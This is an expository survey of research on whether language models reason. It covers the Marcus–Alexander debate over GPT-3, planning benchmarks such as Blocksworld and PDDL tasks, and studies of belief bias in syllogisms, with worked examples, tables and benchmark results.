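In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander reused prompts that Gary Marcus had used to argue that language models lack understanding. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed. By his marking, it passed between five and seven of the nine, and four and a half of the six. In the new answers, the thirsty person with the cold sipped the juice to see whether the grape had spoiled the taste, and the dinner host took the legs off the table instead of sawing up the door.

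Alexander blamed some of the remaining mistakes on the questions. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to be about the first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered "English". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes a similar effect. GPT-3 handled Marcus's older questions well when the prompt presented them as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. A text predictor gives an answer that suits the kind of text it is continuing, which may not be the best answer it can produce.

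In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to answer correctly, but saw no reason to think they had gained "cognitive models of the world". He also suggested that his examples might have entered the training data. Alexander had tried to check for this by testing a similar new example alongside each old one. Marcus offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

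Marcus and Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could have seen improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022), they reran all 80 prompts. The newer version succeeded on 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the 2020 version. But when asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three more join, the newer version answered five, while the 2020 version had correctly answered seven.

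Their objection is a good one, and Alexander's method has a related problem. A model that gets each question right half the time will pass about half of its old failures on a second attempt without having improved. But the rerun doesn't show that progress had stopped either. A five-point rise on so few questions could be due to chance, and Davis and Marcus marked strictly. They counted it as a failure when GPT-3 suggested that someone eating soup ask the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork. They also found that its answers had become much less bizarre.

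Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73 per cent to GPT-3's 63 per cent. She got 11 of the 15 questions right, and GPT-3 got nine and a half. Alexander had picked the questions because earlier models failed them, but even on a random sample of practical reasoning questions, a score of 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The girl and GPT-3 may also have made their mistakes for different reasons.

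A test this small can't show that GPT-3 reasoned like a five-year-old. It can show that some wrong answers don't prove a complete lack of understanding, because nobody would conclude from this girl's four mistakes that she had no model of the world. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI would need a fundamentally new approach at 90 per cent, while Alexander put it at 60.

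Alexander also suggested that people build logical reasoning out of simpler pattern-matching, if their culture teaches them to. His example came from the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Marcus thought the example mattered only to someone who wanted a machine to copy human faults, but it is also relevant to a comparison between human thought and text prediction. However, the man may have been able to draw the conclusion and refused to vouch for it.

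### Later models on similar tests

Marcus's examples did not stay difficult for long. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had used. One reader suspected that the prompts were in its training data. Another replied that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned the right answers that way, because the pages discussing the prompts mostly showed GPT-3's wrong ones. By February 2025 Marcus was criticising ChatGPT for leaving states out of a table of the United States. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o1, given the same task, listed all fifty states and correctly counted the vowels in their names.

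GPT-3's pattern persisted longer on the psychological games. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models and found that GPT-4's choices on the two-step task were more model-based than the average person's. Six of the seven best-known models beat people at the slot machines, mostly without exploring as people do. The two-step result is open to the same doubt as GPT-3's, because a model can score well by heading for wherever it last found treasure.

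Written reasoning changed how models explored. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each player was drawn to uncertainty, or "directed exploration". In their formula, a machine's appeal depends on Q + φS, where Q is its expected payout, S is the uncertainty about that payout, and φ is the player's level of directed exploration. Suppose one machine has an expected payout of 50 and an uncertainty of 2, and another has an expected payout of 48 and an uncertainty of 10. A player with φ = 0 prefers the first machine, but a player with φ = 0.5 values them at 51 and 53 and tries the second.

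More reasoning raised φ above the human level in OpenAI's o3-mini and close to it in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the game had two machines whose average payouts stayed the same. The harder game had four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. More reasoning helped there too, but both models still explored far less effectively than people. GPT-3's failure to explore was therefore not a fixed limit of language models, although the training of these two models went well beyond predicting the next word.

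*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, covers 258 experiments and 50 models released up to April 2026. Most of the experiments concern everyday judgements, such as who deserves blame for an accident. In the experiments presented as text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers. When the human participants were split into two halves, one half's average answers accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other's, after a correction for sample size. Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on mathematics or coding tests.

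Many of these questions have no correct answer, so a model can match people poorly without failing to reason. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 per cent and people scored 79 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable with so few experiments. Memory of the published papers doesn't seem to explain the models' successes. Gemini could name the exact paper behind 29 of 175 sets of materials, but how well it recalled a title wasn't reliably related to how closely it matched people's answers. CogGym can't yet run games in which each turn depends on the last, so it leaves out the slot-machine and spaceship games.

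## Can language models solve planning problems?

A player can make the right choices in the spaceship game by planning or by following a simple rule, so GPT-3's success there proved little about planning. Computer scientists have worked on programs that plan since the beginnings of AI research, and they compare these programs on harder problems, with rules so exact that another program can check every step of an answer. Since 2022 they have given such problems to language models.

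### Three blocks on a table

A formal planning task has a set of objects, a starting state, a list of actions and a goal. A state is a list of true facts, such as "block C is on block A". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. If every precondition of action a is true in state s, the action leads to the state

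s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal is true.

Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the actions, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known set of tasks, a robot hand can hold one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. This is the action of putting a block down:

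```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (ontable ?ob) (clear ?ob)
               (handempty) (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The variable ?ob can stand for any block. The hand must be holding the block beforehand. Afterwards, the block is on the table, the hand is empty, and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

Suppose that block C is on block A, block B is alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Stacking B on C first achieves half of the goal but leaves A under both of them. Moving C to the table and then stacking A on B achieves the other half, but B can't go onto C while A is on top of it. The solution is to build the tower from the bottom by moving C to the table, then stacking B on C and A on B.

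| Step | Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C, the hand is empty |
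| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, the hand is empty |

No plan is shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

A validator is a program that works through a plan in the same way. It checks that every line names a real action, that the action's preconditions are true at that point, and that the goal is true at the end. If the plan left out step 2, the validator would reject it at step 3, because the hand would still be holding C. An unusual plan passes as long as it works, because the validator doesn't compare it with a reference answer.

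In Blocksworld, three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements and ten blocks in about 59 million, so nobody can solve large tasks by listing every possibility. But putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works. Someone who knows this method never has to compare alternative plans. A valid plan therefore shows that a model can do the task, but it is weaker evidence of how the model did it.

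### From GPT-3 to o1

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the first widely used planning test for language models. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) explain that most claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks, whose usual steps a model may simply remember. PlanBench generates new tasks in Blocksworld and in Logistics, which is about delivering packages, and a validator marks the answers. It also includes versions with the meaningful names replaced.

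*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), from the same group, reports that BLOOM, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions all did poorly on Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks. The instruction-following version did best, but its accuracy dropped drastically when the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt for tasks it had solved. In a preliminary test, people solved 78 per cent of the tasks.

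GPT-4 and other language models without reasoning training could solve some simple planning problems, but very few when the wording was misleading. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave a range of models 600 block-stacking tasks, each with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without reasoning training, solved 63 per cent. They then disguised the tasks with misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block, in a version called Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised tasks, or 26 if the prompt included a worked example. The other models of that generation also solved fewer than 5 per cent.

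They also told GPT-4 what the disguised words meant. A model that could combine simple steps of reasoning could then have translated the task into ordinary Blocksworld, solved it there and translated the plan back. GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. Since the prompt explained the disguised words, a failure to understand them can't easily account for the gap. This result is the best evidence for Kambhampati's view that such models worked by approximate retrieval, adapting plans they had seen.

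Then OpenAI released an early version of the reasoning model o1. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary tasks, 52.8 per cent of the Mystery tasks and 37.3 per cent when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a different kind of system and called it an "approximate reasoner". However, it solved only 24 per cent of 110 larger tasks, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 of the small tasks impossible, o1 correctly labelled 27 of them impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. An ordinary planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 tasks in about a quarter of a second each.

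The results were still uneven a few months later. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on five sets of tasks. The full version of o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the highest score, at 63 per cent. The models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, but badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where a robot has to manage its tools and objects get in each other's way.

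### A planning competition

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. They first posted their results in November 2025 and have since added newer models.

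Among the other domains, Childsnack involves making sandwiches for up to 284 children, some with allergies, and Miconic involves taking up to 470 lift passengers to their floors. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor, and in Spanner, someone collects spanners to tighten the nuts on a gate. Rovers is about exploring a planet, and Transport is about delivering packages. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the task impossible.

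Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The validator VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 planning tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced the names in the tasks with random strings, the classical planners' scores stayed the same because these planners don't use the meanings of names.

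| Tasks solved (of 45 per domain) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
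| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead over the planners is small and depends on the choice of domains. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Taking the best score among the three classical planners in each domain gives a total of 253 solved tasks. The models did best in domains where the same few actions repeat many times, such as making sandwiches or collecting spanners, and worse in Rovers and Sokoban.

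Still, these were new tasks, and the model solved them without help from a search program or a checker. If planning is judged by behaviour, the claim that language models can't plan is false of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was true of GPT-3 and almost true of GPT-4. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are reasoning models, so training on text alone can't fully explain their success.

Random names don't completely rule out memory. A model might still identify a disguised task as Sokoban from its grid and pushable objects, then use what it learned about Sokoban in training. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini's written reasoning. Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

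In the four domains Gemini didn't identify, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones. In the four it did identify, it solved 104 and 97. It lost seven tasks in each group, but if recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't identify. This is strong evidence that Gemini wasn't just recalling familiar puzzles, though it isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a task without writing down that it has.

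In its written reasoning for Blocksworld, Gemini often used the recipe of unstacking everything and building up from the table. A person might do the same, but with this method some of the long plans required careful tracking of many steps more than a choice between alternatives. On obfuscated tasks, it wrote far more before answering and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Language models need far more computing than classical planners to solve these tasks. The classical planners typically finish a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. This is a good reason to use a classical planner when a task is already written in PDDL,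 but it isn't evidence about whether the model plans, since planning can be inefficient.

### Names that mislead

Names chosen to confuse a model hurt its planning far more than random strings hurt Gemini's. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model to invent such names, rewarding it for making another model's plan fail and for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The invented names lowered planning success by more than 70 per cent, even on fairly easy tasks, and worked against models with different designs.

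Renaming the actions didn't change the rules of each task, so a classical planner would have found the same plan. The models showed some understanding of the renamed actions, but their reasoning got worse and they corrected fewer of their own mistakes. People would probably make mistakes too if "put down" meant lifting a block. But a careful person could write out a translation and work from that, and reasoning models have enough space in their reasoning to do the same. Their failure suggests that the usual meanings of words influence their planning even when the prompt defines every action exactly.

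In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated the effect of names from the difficulty of the task. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones, leaving the rules and the shortest plans unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks with ordinary names, 47.5 per cent with half the names replaced and 40 per cent with all of them replaced. As more names were replaced, more of its plans contained actions that were badly written or impossible at that point, but it never declined to answer.

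They also looked for a way to estimate the length of a task's shortest plan without solving the task. The best method was an old one from classical planning, which calculates the length as if actions never made a fact false. In the three-block task above, it counts two actions to get B onto C. It counts three to get A onto B, which are lifting C, picking up A and stacking A. It doesn't count putting C down, because it treats the hand as still empty after lifting C. The estimate is 5 actions, while the shortest plan takes 6. Across three domains, the estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths.

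A program can measure this kind of difficulty quite well from the rules alone, but it can't use that measure to predict whether a language model will succeed, because changing the names in a task makes it harder for the model. Debnath and colleagues tested only one old model on a few tasks, and the effect has since shrunk. In Corrêa's tests, GPT-5 solved 26 per cent fewer tasks when the names were replaced with random ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 per cent fewer.

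### Valid plans and short ones

Unlike a classical planner, a language model doesn't guarantee that the plans it returns will work. The validator VAL separated Gemini's valid plans from its failures, and a user without a validator would have had no sure way to do so. Kambhampati proposes letting the model generate plans while a separate program rejects the bad ones until one passes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this method solved 82 per cent of a set of Blocksworld tasks before o1 existed.

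The model can also translate a description into PDDL for a planner, which then does the planning. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33 to 100 per cent in this way. But the translation can fail. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a planner succeeded on only about 9 per cent of translated tasks with 40 objects. This rose to 42 per cent when the model could revise its translation after feedback from the planner.

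Language models are especially bad at recognising that no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked their answers against hidden PDDL files. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the models said so less than 10 per cent of the time. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the possible tasks when the model wrote a complete plan. No combination solved more than 40 per cent when the model acted one step at a time and a single impossible action ended the attempt.

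Acting should not have been harder, because a model could have asked for the description, written a complete plan and then carried it out. Instead, the models mostly acted without checking the current state. The four models in the test included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so newer ones may do better.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open models 1,040 questions about planning tasks and found that two separate abilities explained the pattern of right answers. The first is working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, and the second is working out what any plan could achieve or what every plan must include. In the three-block task, for example, every plan has to lift C.

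In the study's statistical model, the chance of a right answer is the product of two chances, one for each ability. A language model with a 90 per cent chance on the first and a 20 per cent chance on the second would answer correctly 18 per cent of the time, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and more written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. A model needs the second ability to recognise that a task is impossible, because it has to rule out every plan. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the most capable ones.

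A valid plan can also be longer than necessary. In one of PlanBench's examples, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan takes yellow off orange and stacks orange on red, in four actions. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table first, which added two unnecessary actions. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

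A team at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable conclusion. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig out certain blocks and stack them into a tower. When each of these blocks starts in a separate tower, and the lowest one is already on the table, the length of the shortest plan is

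C = 2 × (number of blocks on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

because each obstacle takes two actions to move to the table, and each target except the lowest takes two actions to stack. In their smallest large-scale task, there were 50 blocks, and b3 had to go on top of b16. Seven blocks covered b3 and three covered b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

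Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 target blocks. The classical planner LAMA broke down at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks, though both planners had only 60 seconds per task. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini tracks the shortest possible length with near-perfect precision. But in their own results for this set of tasks, it produced a valid plan about 58 per cent of the time and a shortest plan 21 per cent of the time. When each tower held two target blocks, so that digging one out could affect the other, it found a shortest plan for only 10 per cent of tasks.

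These tasks are also easier than they look, because a short program could produce a shortest plan without any search by following the procedure behind the formula. The drop to 10 per cent suggests that Gemini was good at applying such a procedure but not at finding shortest plans in general, which agrees with what Corrêa and colleagues say.

The tasks give some evidence of how the model works. Bohnet and colleagues point out that Blocksworld has the same structure as the path-star graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed, with the table at the centre and each tower as a path. A summary of Gemini's reasoning on the 50-block task shows it listing the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16 before choosing its first action. When it succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, which would fit a method that works through the towers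 block by block. It also solved many of the tasks when the researchers rewrote them as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or a table, though it began to fail at smaller task sizes.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models fail once a puzzle gets complicated enough. They gave four puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models that didn't reason in writing. The models without written reasoning did better on the easiest versions. Written reasoning helped on versions of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest, however much computation they could use. The reasoning models also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them.

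One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. You have to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and fifteen take 32,767.

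Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that the longest answers would exceed the amount of text a model can write. If each move takes ten tokens, a 13-disc answer needs about 82,000 tokens, more than Gemini could write in Corrêa's tests. A model that gives up on such an answer may still understand the puzzle. But the limit can't explain failures on puzzles with seven or eight discs, which take only 127 or 255 moves.

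In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may stay with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's versions have no solution. With a boat for three, for example, at most five pairs can get across. A model's failure to solve an impossible puzzle is not evidence about its planning, although a good planner would have noticed that the puzzle was impossible, and models are poor at that.

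Later results also weigh against Apple's broad conclusion. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing length, and it solved 73 per cent without help, though they used a language model to mark the answers. In Corrêa's tests, which used a proper validator, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for the lift problem. Apple was right that the models of early 2025 failed on long puzzles, but the length at which they failed was not a fixed limit.

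The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a known procedure determines every move. A player who knows the procedure has no decisions to make, so a mistake at move 600 is an error in carrying out a plan. Likewise, a model that gets all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right has shown that it can follow a long procedure accurately, but not that it can plan.

### Newer models and messier problems

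Newer models' scores on the old tests vary widely. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests without a planner, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where GPT-4 had scored almost nothing, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33 per cent. This gap may not reflect a difference in ability between the two models, because the amount of written reasoning can make a large difference to scores and a language model marked the answers.

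Language models have improved quickly at spatial puzzles, from a low base. *MindTopo* (2026) tests whether models can reason about spatial properties such as knots, order and enclosure, and plan actions that depend on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the competition winners on PDDL tasks, averaged 4 per cent on the planning puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from OpenAI, averaged 50 per cent. It solved 82 per cent of the easiest puzzles, on which people scored 99.9 per cent, and 18 per cent of the hardest. So a model can plan well from written rules but poorly in space, even on puzzles that people find very easy.

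Everyday planning is harder still for current models. *LiveGeo* (2026) tests them on itineraries lasting several days, in which every place has to fit with the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, each with 8.7 per cent of itineraries correct. The models could often suggest sensible individual places, but one bad choice can make a whole itinerary wrong. Itineraries also depend on facts that no prompt lists in full, such as opening hours and travel times, so a failure may come from a factual error as easily as from bad planning.

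## Can language models deduce, or do they imitate arguments?

Every line of a Blocksworld plan depends on a small deduction. For example, if the hand is already holding block C, it can't pick up block B. Recent models can write plans with hundreds of correct steps, but a correct plan doesn't show how the model concluded that each step was possible. Training text contains many good arguments with true conclusions, so a model could learn to write sentences that sound like arguments, and to accept conclusions it has often read, without working out whether the conclusions follow from the premises.

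### A valid argument can have a false conclusion

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples in which an argument's validity doesn't match the truth of its conclusion. "All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. An argument of the same form would show that mice are insects, because all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

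A model that judges an argument only by whether its conclusion is true will misjudge the arguments about whales and roses. It will correctly accept the argument that all birds have feathers, robins are birds, and therefore robins have feathers, so that argument can't be used to test whether the model is deducing.

As in planning tests, invented words and newly generated problems help rule out recalled answers. Irrelevant premises make it harder for a model to succeed by using every sentence in the prompt. Researchers can also ask for longer proofs than the model has seen, because a model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it six times in a proof even if its examples never used it more than five times.

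### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, combined most of these controls in a test called PrOntoQA. A program makes up a chain of categories and writes it out as simple sentences. In an example with ordinary words, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. Given that Fae is a cat, the model has to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two steps, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous, and doesn't use the sentences about mammals and vertebrates. The fictional version replaces the category names with words like "wumpus".

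Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 on proofs of one, three and five steps, with 400 problems for each combination of conditions. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. The sentences were so simple that a program could translate each line of the model's answer back into logic and check whether it followed from the lines before.

The original GPT-3 did no better than chance. A later version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, did quite well on the one-step and three-step proofs. On five-step proofs with invented names, 93.2 per cent of its steps followed strictly from what it had already established. But its accuracy on whole proofs fell to chance when the prompt listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof used them.

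GPT-3's successor usually first went wrong by taking a valid step that didn't help complete the proof. For example, after showing that Fae is a carnivore, it might deduce that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The longer it strayed from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return to it. The model could therefore deduce one step at a time but was poor at planning, which means choosing steps that lead to a goal. Judging it only by its final answers would have made this weakness look like an inability to deduce.

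The model did much better when the categories were real and the rules were true. It then did as well on five-step proofs as on three-step ones, apparently because it could skip steps by using what it already knew about animals. When the rules were false, as in "all mammals are cats", it did slightly worse than with invented words. Its solved examples were as long as the proofs it had to write, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could write proofs longer than the examples.

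### A bias that people and models shared

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with language models on new problems of the types psychologists use. For an extended version of this research, they recruited 625 people online in 2023 and gave each person one problem of each type. They later added another 360 people, who were offered a 50 pence bonus for solving Wason's card problem, because the first group had done badly on it. The models included DeepMind's Chinchilla, several versions of Google's PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

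In one example, all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Many people accept this argument, although it is invalid. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form: all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

People and models were both more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The largest effect was that both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises. Logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and a medium-sized PaLM 2 relied mostly on believability, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones. GPT-3.5 called nearly every argument valid when the arguments used invented words.

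The bias depended on how hard the problem was. In the easiest task, people and models had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Both nearly always chose correctly, and belief had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On Wason's cards, both did better with realistic rules, such as one about passengers and passports, than with arbitrary ones. But when people made mistakes, they tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card that shows the "if" part to be false, which can't break the rule. This suggests that they solved the problem differently.

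Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the shared bias. The models may have copied it from people's writing, or people and models may both have learned that believable statements are usually the right ones to expect. Either way, showing belief bias does not mean that a model fails to reason as people do. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a single network produced both biased and logical answers, depending on the problem. Many researchers had assumed that logical answers would require a second system alongside the network. This result suggests that a second system is unnecessary, though it does not show how the work is divided inside the network.

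### How the bias shrank

Belief bias was severe in some models of early 2024. Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions for *BIS Reasoning 1.0*. Claude 3 Opus accepted 7 per cent of them as valid, GPT-4o accepted 80 per cent, and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7 per cent. The smaller GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8 per cent at its medium reasoning setting but only 69.2 per cent at its lowest.

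The correct answer was "yes" every time, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of deduction on their own. Claude 3 Opus's score is more informative. It rejected 93 per cent of the valid arguments, which it could hardly have done by guessing, so it must have been responding to the false conclusions or to something that went with them. It scored much higher, 61 per cent, on another set of such problems.

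Poddar and colleagues included invalid arguments too. They expanded 40 syllogisms to 160 by substituting invented words and swapping the order of the premises. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 |
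| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the ordinary and invented-word versions of a syllogism 99.2 per cent of the time, so it can't have relied much on prior knowledge of the conclusions. The differences in the table don't measure only the effect of belief, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions in invented words as unbelievable. Reasoning training didn't guarantee a good result, since one Qwen reasoning model accepted only 43 per cent of the valid arguments.

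Syllogisms have few possible forms, and a model could have learned from textbooks which ones are valid. Applying a memorised rule is still a kind of deduction, since people do it too, but it requires much less than finding a long proof.

In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked at argument forms on which Aristotle's logic and modern logic disagree. In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies "some hairy animals are unicorns", because it assumes that unicorns exist. This inference is invalid in modern logic, because the first statement can be true even if there are no unicorns. All 24 forms in the test are valid in Aristotle's logic, but only 15 are valid in modern logic. A model that calls every form valid will therefore match modern logic 62.5 per cent of the time.

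Qwen's smallest model did almost exactly that. GPT-5 agreed with modern logic on all 9,600 problems, in both English and Chinese. Reinforcement learning seems to have made a large difference. On English problems about things that exist, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with modern logic 70 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. Prompting a model to think step by step had a smaller effect.

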